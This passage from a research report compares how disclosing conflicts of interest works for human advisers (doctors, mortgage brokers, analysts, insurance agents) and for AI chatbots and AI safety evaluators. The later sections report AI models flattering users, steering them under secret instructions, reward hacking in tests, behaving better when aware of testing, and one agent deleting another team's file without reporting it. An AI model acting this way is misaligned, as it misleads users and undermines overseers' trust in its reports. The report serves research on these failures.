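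Researchers can't tell from total prescriptions which of these happened more often. In Robertson's surgeon example, they would need to know how many operations an unpaid surgeon would recommend to the same patients. A fall from 85 operations to 75 would look like progress if that number were 70, but like harm if it were 85.

### Borrowers who saw a mortgage broker's pay

Patients seem to have reacted too little to disclosure, if at all, but American borrowers in a government experiment reacted too much. The experiment concerned mortgage brokers, who earn part of their income from lenders. A lender sets a par rate, the interest rate at which it will buy a loan for its face value. If the borrower agrees to a higher rate, the lender pays the broker a premium. On a $100,000 loan, the premium was typically about $1,000 for a rate 0.25 percentage points above par and $2,500 for a rate 0.75 points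 above. The broker can keep this money or use it to reduce the borrower's upfront fees, which suits some borrowers.

In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed making brokers disclose the premium and credit it to the borrower. The department thought many borrowers wrongly believed their broker was shopping around for them. Lenders that deal directly with borrowers also profit from higher rates, but the proposal did not require them to disclose anything. A broker's form might therefore list charges of $4,000 and subtract a $2,500 payment from the lender, leaving the borrower to pay $1,500. A direct lender offering the same loan would list only the $1,500.

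In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), Lacko and Pappalardo, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), tested how borrowers would use this information. They showed about 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans and asked which was cheaper and which they would choose. Participants did not know that one loan represented a broker's offer and the other a direct lender's.

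The economists randomly divided participants into five groups of 103 or 104. Three groups each saw a different disclosure of the premium for the broker's loan, and the other two saw none. Everyone compared one pair of loans in which the broker's was cheaper and another in which both cost the same.

| Share of participants | No disclosure (two groups) | Department's original version | Revised version | Version with FTC wording |
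|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the cheaper loan | about 90% | 71% | 72% | 63% |
| Chose the cheaper loan | 85% and 94% | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| Recognised that two loans cost the same | 95% and 99% | 49% | 53% | 57% |

All three versions of the disclosure did significant harm. When the broker's loan was cheaper, between 16% and 27% of people who saw a disclosure chose the more expensive loan, compared with 3% or fewer of those who saw none. When the loans cost the same, about 60% of people who saw a disclosure preferred one, and 75% to 90% of these chose the direct lender's. That choice would cost the borrower nothing, but it would take business from brokers, and Lacko and Pappalardo warn that weaker competition could make mortgages more expensive for everyone.

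Misreading seems to have done more harm than distrust. In each of the three disclosure groups, the share who chose the cheaper loan was only 2 to 6 percentage points below the share who had correctly identified it, so most of the people who chose badly had probably misjudged the costs. The form already showed the result of the subtraction, but people apparently mistook a large payment to someone else, printed among the costs, for an additional cost to them.

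The experiment is good evidence about that disclosure but weaker evidence about conflicted advice, because nobody recommended a loan. Participants also had no money at stake and could not bargain with the broker, though bargaining was one of the ways the department expected disclosure to help. The economists had shortened the forms, so participants were more likely to notice the premium than they would be in the papers for a real mortgage. The economists calculated that mistakes on the scale of one of their scenarios would cost borrowers hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but cautioned that this was not an estimate of the real cost.

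Lacko and Pappalardo recommended showing the cost of the loan more clearly and helping borrowers compare offers. They also suggested that it might be enough to tell borrowers that a broker is not necessarily shopping on their behalf. This would correct the mistaken belief that worried the department, and it would not give borrowers another figure to misinterpret.

### Small and large investors

Stock analysts' conflicts of interest were public long before Enron collapsed. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) counts an analyst as affiliated if the analyst's firm belongs to an investment bank that handled the share issue of the company being rated. An investor with internet access could usually find this connection in the company's press releases. The question is whether investors used this information.

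Analysts' ratings were too favourable to take literally. Only 4.5% were negative, and anyone who simply followed the ratings lost money. Over every period from three months to five years, stocks recommended by affiliated analysts did worse than those recommended by unaffiliated analysts. A sensible investor would therefore have shifted each rating down a step, treating "buy" as "hold" and "hold" as "sell", and would have been even more sceptical of affiliated analysts.

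Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared ratings with trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002. They used trade size to separate large investors, mostly institutions such as pension funds, from small ones, mostly individuals. The table shows how each group's trading departed from normal after a rating.

| Rating | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy, unaffiliated analyst | Bought | Bought |
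| Strong buy, affiliated analyst | No unusual buying | Bought |
| Buy | No unusual buying | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No unusual trading |

Large investors behaved much like the rational receivers of economic theory, but small investors took the ratings at face value and did not distinguish between the two kinds of analyst.

The difficulty of finding out each analyst's affiliation could explain part of this, but not all. Even someone who knew nothing about a particular analyst could have learned that ratings were generally high. Small investors could also have favoured analysts at firms that never handled share issues. Those firms are easy to identify and their analysts' ratings had the least upward bias, yet small investors showed no unusual reaction to their recommendations.

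The two economists doubt that small investors were just inattentive, because people who follow ratings should notice that hardly any are "sell". This argument is weaker than their others, since someone who reads one stock's rating in the newspaper never sees how rare "sell" ratings are. Trade size is also an imperfect way to tell small investors from institutions, because an institution can split a large order into small ones.

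The study did not compare periods with and without a disclosure rule, so it cannot show what a clear warning beside each rating would have achieved. It does suggest that making information public mainly helps investors who employ people to find and interpret it. The data also do not show why the ratings were too high. Analysts tend to choose which companies to cover and may pick those they sincerely like. It would be hard to convey such optimism by disclosing bank ties, though large investors allowed for it anyway.

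### Insurance agents who could recommend something else

The clearest evidence on financial advisers comes from India. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) sent trained auditors posing as customers to life insurance agents. The auditors worked from scripts, so the researchers could compare the advice that different agents gave to people with similar needs.

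Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies during a fixed period. Whole life insurance combines cover with savings, usually on poor terms. One savings-linked policy from India's largest insurer cost a 35-year-old man Rs 25,186 a year for 16 years. Term insurance with the same initial cover cost Rs 2,767 a year. If he bought the term insurance and saved the difference at the 8% interest the government guaranteed, he would have about Rs 1.32 million after 25 years, compared with Rs 878,000 from the savings-linked policy.

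Agents had a financial incentive to recommend the savings-linked policy anyway. On premiums like these, the commission limits at one Indian bank would allow an agent to earn up to about Rs 8,800 in the first year for the savings-linked policy, compared with about Rs 690 for the term policy. When auditors described needs that term insurance suited best, only 5% of agents recommended term insurance alone.

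On 1 July 2010, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commissions, but only on unit-linked policies, a form of whole life insurance that invests the savings in shares. Agents already had to disclose the total charges on these policies. The new rule therefore gave customers more information about the agent's conflict of interest but not about the cost, which makes it an unusually clean test of conflict disclosure.

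The auditors made 149 visits shortly before the rule took effect and 108 shortly after. They began each visit by asking about unit-linked policies.

| Policies the agent recommended | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-linked | 83% | 56% |
| Other whole life | 15% | 43% |
| Term | 1% | 1% |

Agents replaced one high-commission product with another whose commission they could leave undisclosed. Cain had warned that advisers might avoid triggering a disclosure rule without avoiding the conflict itself, and these agents seem to have done so. In half the visits the auditor also asked about commissions, but this made no significant difference. Agents apparently responded to the duty to disclose rather than to signs of suspicion from the customer.

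The study had no comparison group of agents unaffected by the rule, and the mix of agents changed between the two periods. The share who worked for the large state-owned insurer rose by 15 percentage points. Agents for state-owned insurers were 42 points less likely to recommend unit-linked policies, so this shift could account for about 6 points of the fall. After adjusting for this shift and for differences between auditors and locations, Anagol and colleagues still found a 19-point fall in recommendations of unit-linked policies and a 17-point rise in recommendations of other whole life policies.

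The fall was significant among agents for state-owned insurers (30 points) but not among agents for private ones (7 points). The stock market regulator had been publicly calling for tighter supervision of unit-linked policies, which may also have contributed by making agents wary of them. However, recommendations dropped suddenly when the rule took effect, which is hard to explain by a gradual loss of enthusiasm.

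A rule that covered every policy would have kept agents from hiding their commissions, but its effects might have been quite different and can't be predicted from this study. Anagol and colleagues recommend consistent disclosure requirements for products that can substitute for each other.

Another of their experiments, this time randomised, supports the case for a second adviser. Some auditors who needed cheap cover told agents they had heard that whole life insurance was a good product. When they said they had heard this from a friend, 9% of agents included term insurance in their recommendation, compared with 19% when they said they had heard it from a rival agent. But the agents who responded to competition mostly recommended term insurance on top of a whole life policy, which the customer did not need.

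### Comparing the field with the laboratory

The laboratory experiments suggest that people seldom discount advice by the right amount when a conflict is disclosed, and the field evidence broadly agrees. The direction of the error seems to depend on how the disclosure is presented. A letter about a familiar doctor had no visible effect on patients' trust, while a dollar figure beside the price of a loan led people to wrongly reject the cheaper loan. Even experts do not always react to disclosure. Medical journal reviewers who saw authors' conflicts of interest gave much the same ratings as those who did not. *Moving towards less biased research* (Yarborough, 2021) cites this result as evidence that science relies too heavily on disclosure. Large investors did adjust, but they make such judgments every day and lose money when they are wrong.

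Disclosure affected trust less in the hospital trial than in the laboratory. Clients in Sah and Feiler's experiment were much more likely to want a different adviser when he disclosed a bonus, but they knew almost nothing else about him. A patient may know how well her doctor listens and explains things, and how he handled her last illness, so one new fact should affect her opinion less. Asking for a new adviser in an experiment is also much easier than finding a new specialist.

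The evidence is more consistent on whether advisers avoid conflicts. In the dot-counting experiments, many advisers gave up a conflict of interest when they would have had to disclose it, and the decline in small payments to doctors fits this. But those advisers gave up only a few dollars and had to disclose any conflict they kept. Doctors with large consulting fees had far more to lose, and the Indian agents could avoid disclosure by selling another product.

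The most worrying laboratory result, that advisers exaggerate more after disclosing, remains largely untested in the field. Indian agents almost never recommended term insurance even before the rule, so by that measure their advice could hardly get worse. Payment records don't include the advice given. Prescription records reflect doctors' decisions, but disclosure also changes which doctors accept money, and that change can be mistaken for exaggeration.

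Suppose ten doctors take money from a drug company. Eight accept lunches, which lead each of them to write 2 unnecessary prescriptions a month. The other two have consulting contracts, which lead each of them to write 10. Together they write 36 unnecessary prescriptions a month, or 3.6 per paid doctor. After a disclosure law, six of the eight give up the lunches and stop overprescribing. The total falls to 24, but only four paid doctors are left, so their average rises to 6. A researcher who compared paid doctors before and after the law might conclude that disclosure had made them more biased, although no individual doctor had become more biased. A patient who finds her doctor listed as paid would still be right to discount his advice more than before.

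These data show just as little evidence of pressure to comply. The patients in the hospital trial learned of the conflict from a letter before they saw the doctor. The die-roll experiments suggest that this may have avoided much of the pressure that a spoken disclosure creates. Patients might respond differently if the doctor told them about the payments in person.

Disclosure may also have had little effect in the field because the disclosures were incomplete or shown too briefly to read. In experiments, researchers make sure that the conflicts are real and the notices accurate. Lexchin describes a study of 270 American doctors who wrote treatment guidelines, of whom 37% declared no financial conflict but had received industry payments. In the United Kingdom, the industry's database lists only about 55% of payments and benefits under the name of the doctor who received them. Speakers at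 medical conferences show the slide listing their conflicts for a median of two seconds. When people do not respond to disclosures like these, we cannot tell whether they would respond to a complete one that they had time to read.

A better field test could build on the Indian method. Auditors with identical needs would visit advisers before and after a disclosure rule took effect, in places where it applied and places where it did not. Because the researchers would know which product suited the auditor, they could measure how biased the advice was and whether the bias increased. They would also need records of what real clients bought, since auditors do not bear the consequences of following the advice.

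## What happens when users are told about an AI system's incentives

People increasingly ask chatbots such as ChatGPT for advice they might once have sought from a doctor, a broker or a friend. A chatbot's advice can be biased even though it earns no commission. The company that runs it may instruct it to promote a sponsor's products. It may also have learned to prefer worse answers because of a training pressure, which is any feature of its training that rewards some answers for reasons other than their truth.

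Chatbots have a well-studied incentive towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users and flattering them even when they are wrong. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people give higher ratings to answers that take their side, training rewards the chatbot for agreeing with them, whether or not they are right. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) attribute sycophancy to imperfect feedback during training, which they say can be expensive or impossible to improve.

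Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models flatter users and how this affects them. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them 51% of the time. In a later experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got approval were more convinced they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers higher, so a developer who trains on user ratings is likely to reinforce the flattery.

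Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that forum users may be harsher than most people. But chatbots were also more sycophantic than human advisers in their own experiment, where people discussed how much of a £97 prize to give to charity. The chatbot affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

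In the experiments below, chatbots had much the same instructions whether or not users saw a warning. The results are therefore mainly evidence about whether users can protect themselves, and provide little evidence about whether disclosure would change an AI adviser's behaviour.

### A banner about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning could undo the effects of sycophancy. The 2,610 participants each discussed a personal conflict with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The other three each saw a different banner above the chat throughout. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third added that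 this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The plain label had no measurable effect, although recent legislative proposals have focused on labels of this kind. This is not very surprising, because such a label gives users no reason to think the advice is biased. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people thought less of a reply when they believed it came from AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) found that correct source labels made little difference to how people rated the advice.

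The two warnings about flattery lowered trust slightly. The table compares their effects with the effect of sycophancy in the earlier live-chat experiment. Effects are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The figures in the first column are approximate conversions from the published results.

| Outcome | Effect of an approving rather than disapproving chatbot | Effect of the flattery warning | Effect of the warning that also mentioned harms |
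|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.28 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was right | +0.63 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.26 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The warnings offset between one-third and two-thirds of the extra trust, but only about one-seventh of people's extra conviction that they were right. Neither warning had a significant effect on the last two outcomes.

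Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence, but their data do not rule out a small benefit. They had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and that they would conclude there was no such benefit only if the data ruled one out. For people's belief that they were right, the data are compatible with a benefit of 0.19 from the first warning and 0.20 from the second. Even a benefit of 0.20 would offset less than a third of the effect in the first column.

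That column also overstates how much a warning could undo. It compares approval with disapproval, so part of the 0.63 may come from people whom the disapproving chatbot persuaded that they were wrong. A user who heeded the warning perfectly would ignore the flattery and keep her original opinion, but she still wouldn't have heard the disapproving chatbot's criticism.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak effect. The warnings did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and flattery may work through those feelings. People may also assume that the warning applies to others, much as patients suspect the medical profession but trust their own doctor. Or a warning may make users wrongly believe they understand the system, which could lead them to rely on it more. Another, simpler reason may be that a warning about flattery does not supply the other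 person's point of view, which Cheng and colleagues found sycophantic replies were less likely to consider.

### Labels on particular replies

A more elaborate disclosure had a much larger effect in an experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Its 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose from a short list. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful view. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. Participants rated the truth of a statement of that view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

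Of the participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window and the other 238 used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice in the middle of the screen warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in its latest reply. A short tutorial followed. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden incentive it might serve. They could also open a running summary of the chatbot's tactics.

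The average rating moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM (from about 37 to 53) and 3.3 points with it (from about 36 to 39). DISARM therefore reduced the shift by 12 points, or half a standard deviation, and the data are compatible with a true effect of between 8 and 16 points. Participants became about 11 points more confident in their ratings with or without DISARM.

Participants' opinions of the chatbot changed more than their intention to act on its advice. On a seven-point scale, trust in its good intentions averaged 5.0 without the DISARM interface and 3.5 with it, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. Ratings of how ethical it was fell by 0.85 standard deviations, but the intention to act on at least some of its advice fell by 0.52. Someone who judged the interface by the loss of trust would therefore overestimate how much it protected people.

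Maier and colleagues found a wider gap between trust and action. Their participants rated chatbots as far more trustworthy than human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, but donations did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is not very surprising, since chatbots and people suggested almost the same donation, about £36. Still, it shows that trust in an adviser can be a poor predictor of what people do.

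DISARM users questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They argued with the substance of its advice in 28% and accepted its framing without resistance in 40%. Users who went along with the chatbot more often tended to move further towards its aim. That may be because resisting reduced the chatbot's influence, or because people who were harder to persuade resisted more.

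### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

| | Banner about flattery | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| What users learned | The chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong | Which phrases were manipulative, and what aim they might serve |
| How they learned it | A banner above the chat | An interruption, a tutorial, tags on replies and a summary |
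| What the chatbot did | Approved of their behaviour | Argued for a view they doubted |
| Main outcome | Judgment of their own behaviour in a real conflict | Agreement with a statement before and after the chat |

The banner described only a possibility, like a brokerage's notice that its staff "may" hold a security, so users had to work out for themselves when the chatbot was flattering them. DISARM marked the replies in which the chatbot was manipulating users and described its possible aim. The interruption also made the disclosure hard to miss. Smith and colleagues tested all the parts of the interface together, so their results don't show whether the tags would have worked without the interruption.

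The kind of influence may matter just as much. Suppose a woman starts with a rating of 35, and a manipulative chatbot would move her to 50. If a warning leads her to ignore the chatbot, she stays at 35, which is complete success by the experiment's measure. But suppose a man thinks he was 30% to blame for a quarrel, when a fair observer would say 60%, and a flattering chatbot tells him he was hardly to blame. If he ignores it, he still thinks he was 30% to blame, because the main problem was his own opinion, which discounting the chatbot does not correct.

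The outcomes may also have differed in how easy they were to change. Admitting fault in a real quarrel is probably harder than moving a slider about a general topic. DISARM's users had just seen evidence that the chatbot was manipulating them, and some may have returned to their original rating to avoid looking gullible. Testing each kind of warning on both kinds of chatbot would help to separate these explanations.

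### Sponsored recommendations

Neither experiment involved a commercial conflict of interest, but such conflicts are likely to become common. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) note in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* that OpenAI and Google already make money from their AI products through advertising. They also found that ChatGPT stated a personal preference for a product in 79% of the answers in which it recommended one, and that chatbots often recommended different products when asked again. A user who sees only one answer has little chance of telling whether a sponsor influenced it.

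*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how disclosed sponsorship affects what people choose. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each picked a book from a large catalogue and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to one of five leading AI models. The last column of the table shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

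| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
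| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels together reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Judging by the published margins of error, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. Instructions to persuade had raised that share by 34 points, so even a 12-point fall would leave most of the influence in place. The comparison is also slightly imperfect, because the group with labels took part about two weeks after the group without them, in a separate study.

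These labels were more specific than the banner about flattery because they marked individual books. But much of the chatbots' influence seems to have come from how they described the unsponsored books. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot raised doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly. A "Sponsored" label doesn't show users that this is happening, but an interface like DISARM might have flagged the doubts. This explanation is tentative because the models chose their own tactics, and some may have suited customers who were easier to persuade.

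The chatbots used almost the same tactics with and without labels, so they showed no sign of exaggerating as human advisers did after disclosing a conflict. But they occasionally presented the sponsorship as evidence of a book's quality or relevance. This encourages the mistake, which readers of sponsored blog posts seem to make, of taking sponsorship as a sign of expertise.

The experiment is better evidence of influence than of harm. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books should have been about as good as the others. Participants could swap their book for $1, and the share who kept it did not differ significantly between the groups. After Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in every group whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. The fall was just as large among people who had seen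 the labels, so they apparently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), Farmer and Harding found that explicit signals of a profit motive can make people willing to pay less for products recommended by AI than for products recommended by humans.

### When a warning weakens good advice

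Every participant in the DISARM experiment faced a manipulative chatbot, so resisting was always right. The results therefore don't show whether people learned to recognise manipulation or simply rejected whatever the interface flagged. There was also some sign of wider suspicion. By the end, after learning what the chatbot had been doing, DISARM's users had lost more faith than the other group that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind.

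Human advisers who disclose a conflict can lose clients' trust even when their advice is good. Something similar happened to a chatbot in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such view with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' consensus without making anything up.

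Before the conversation, one group read nothing. A second read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political side they opposed, and that this could bias its answers. The fourth read the same warning along with facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

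| What participants read first | Fall in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| General notice about bias | About 1.2 |
| Warning about the training data | 0.93 |
| The same warning, with facts about Altman | 0.86 |

The general notice had no measurable effect on persuasion, but the two partisan warnings reduced it by 23% and 28%. The share of people who gave up the misconception entirely fell from 34% with no notice to 22% with the strongest warning. These were changes in stated beliefs after one short conversation, so it is unclear how long the changes lasted or whether they affected behaviour.

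As with the banner and DISARM, a more pointed warning had more effect than a general one. But here, greater resistance meant more people kept a mistaken belief. The warnings also gave people little help in judging the arguments. Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans read that it leaned left, but it had the same instructions for both.

People also did not discount the advice in the way the warning implied they should. A Republican who favours rent control and hears a supposedly left-leaning chatbot argue against it has extra reason to believe the argument, since it goes against the chatbot's alleged bias. Yet the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the position of the participant's party. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest in the conversation.

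### Who would write the labels

Before each reply, the chatbot had to plan whether to use a manipulative tactic, which one, and what hidden aim it would serve. DISARM's interface took its labels from this plan, which would not normally be available. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would have no reason to share such a plan, so an outside tool would have to detect manipulation from the conversation alone.

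Smith and colleagues tried to identify which replies were manipulative, but gave up. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11, barely better than chance. If careful human readers often disagree about which replies are manipulative, it is unclear what a correct label would be.

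Pressures from training may be even harder to label. The DISARM chatbot had explicit instructions that the interface could reveal. A chatbot that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery may have no hidden instruction and no plan to flatter, so a label would have to be based on an independent measure of how biased its answers are.

Unreliable labels could also do more harm than good. Suppose that 10 of every 100 conversations involve a manipulative chatbot, and that labels keep each of those users 12 points closer to the view they started with, as in the DISARM experiment, for a total benefit of 120 points. Suppose the detector also flags 18 of the 90 honest conversations, and each false alarm leaves a user 7 points further from a correct answer. The total harm is 126 points, slightly more than the benefit, even though the detector catches every manipulative chatbot.

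## Would publishing training pressures improve reliance on an AI system's safety conclusions?

AI developers now use AI systems as research assistants, including to judge whether a model, experiment or plan is safe. Readers of these safety conclusions are in much the same position as patients or investors. They often cannot check the work themselves, and training may have rewarded the AI for saying "safe". A developer could disclose this pressure, as a broker discloses a commission.

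There seems to be no direct test of whether publishing training pressures would help readers judge how much to rely on an AI system's safety conclusions. The closest evidence suggests that a general statement about those pressures would help little. A measured error rate should help more, but only if the tests used to measure it resemble the work in question.

### What developers could publish

A developer could describe what its training rewarded. If the graders (the people or programs that score a model's answers during training) gave higher marks to reports approving experiments, readers would have reason to doubt such reports. The developer could also list the model's known faults, such as a habit of writing what a grader would like or rating its own work above better work by others. It could disclose its commercial interest in a quick launch, or publish how often the model cheats or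 gets safety judgments wrong.

The first three disclosures mostly indicate which way the conclusions might lean, and only a rate indicates how far. Disclosing the commercial interest is probably the least informative, since everyone knows that AI companies want to sell their products. That interest is also the developer's, so it can bias the AI's conclusions only through the model's training or instructions.

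Developers already publish some information about training pressures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.8, the company reported that a monitor of the model's internal activity had detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. For Claude Fable 5, it reported that the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. Readers can't work out from these disclosures how often either model would wrongly call a plan safe.

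OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's methods, including fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each. In guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI also says reports need to explain how evaluators checked for cheating and for refusals that could hide what a model can do.

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both require some disclosure, but neither makes developers tell the public what training rewarded or how often a model's safety judgments are wrong. As adopted in 2024, the EU act makes developers of general-purpose models document for regulators what a model's design optimises for, and publish a summary of the training data. The California act, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside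 evaluators took part.

### Why an error rate is more useful than a warning

Suppose that 90% of the systems a team examines are safe, and that its AI says "safe" for 98% of those. Let f be the share of unsafe systems that the AI also calls safe. After a "safe" verdict, the chance that the system is actually unsafe is

0.1f / (0.1f + 0.9 × 0.98)

| Unsafe systems the AI calls safe (f) | Chance of being unsafe after a "safe" verdict | Chance of being unsafe after an "unsafe" verdict |
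|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 83% |
| 60% | 6.4% | 69% |
| 98% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the AI reports "safe" equally often whatever it examines, so its verdict is worthless and the reader's estimate of the risk stays at 10%.

If she learns only that the AI is under pressure to say "safe", she can't tell which of the three rows applies. The pressure may have had no effect, or it may have made the AI approve nearly everything. If she thinks the three rows are equally likely, she will put the risk after a "safe" verdict at about 6%. That is roughly five times the true risk if the first row is correct, and well below the true risk of 10% if the last row is correct.

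This affects her decision. If her team releases systems only when the risk is below 2%, the warning alone would lead her to reject a sound conclusion in the first row. She could accept it if the published rate were 10%, and would know to look further if the rate were 60%.

Any estimate of f would be uncertain. Testers could estimate it by planting dangerous flaws in 50 systems and giving them to the AI. If it called five of them safe, the estimate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The risk after a "safe" verdict would then be between about 0.4% and 2.4%, so the test would not settle whether the system met the team's 2% limit. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the estimate too low.

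The reader also needs to know how common unsafe systems are. With f at 10%, the chance that a system judged "safe" is actually unsafe is about 1% if 90% of systems are safe, but about 9% if only half are.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Some measured rates of cheating by AI models are already public. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 17 sets of safety tests, one of which measures reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating. Gray Swan ran 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios and published the share of runs in which each model cheated.

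GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

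These figures are much more useful than a notice that training can reward cheating. Such a notice might apply to every model in the list, yet the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. The figures also come from an outside company, which does not publish its test items, to keep them out of models' training data. According to InternetUA, most public data on model safety come from developers' own tests.

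But none of these percentages could substitute for f. An agent that never cheats might still overlook a danger, and one that cheats on coding tasks might still assess other systems reliably. Each rate is also an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A team whose work resembled that one scenario could expect the first model to cheat almost every time and the second to cheat only about 4% of the time.

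Cheating rates also vary widely from one set of tests to another. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three estimates from cybersecurity tests. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark, a second audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own audit of 22 models found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and counted cheating in different ways, so the figures do not all measure the same thing. Still, someone who had seen only the lowest figure would not have expected the highest. NIST also cautions that its analysis tool could have missed some cheating.

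Cheating rates for agents that work alone may be especially misleading for research teams of several agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated too, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

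A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If it makes a model more careful, the model's published error rate will be lower than its error rate in ordinary work.

### Whether a model changes its advice when it learns about an incentive

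Human advisers sometimes exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. An AI adviser might also change its advice if its instructions or training data included information about its incentives.

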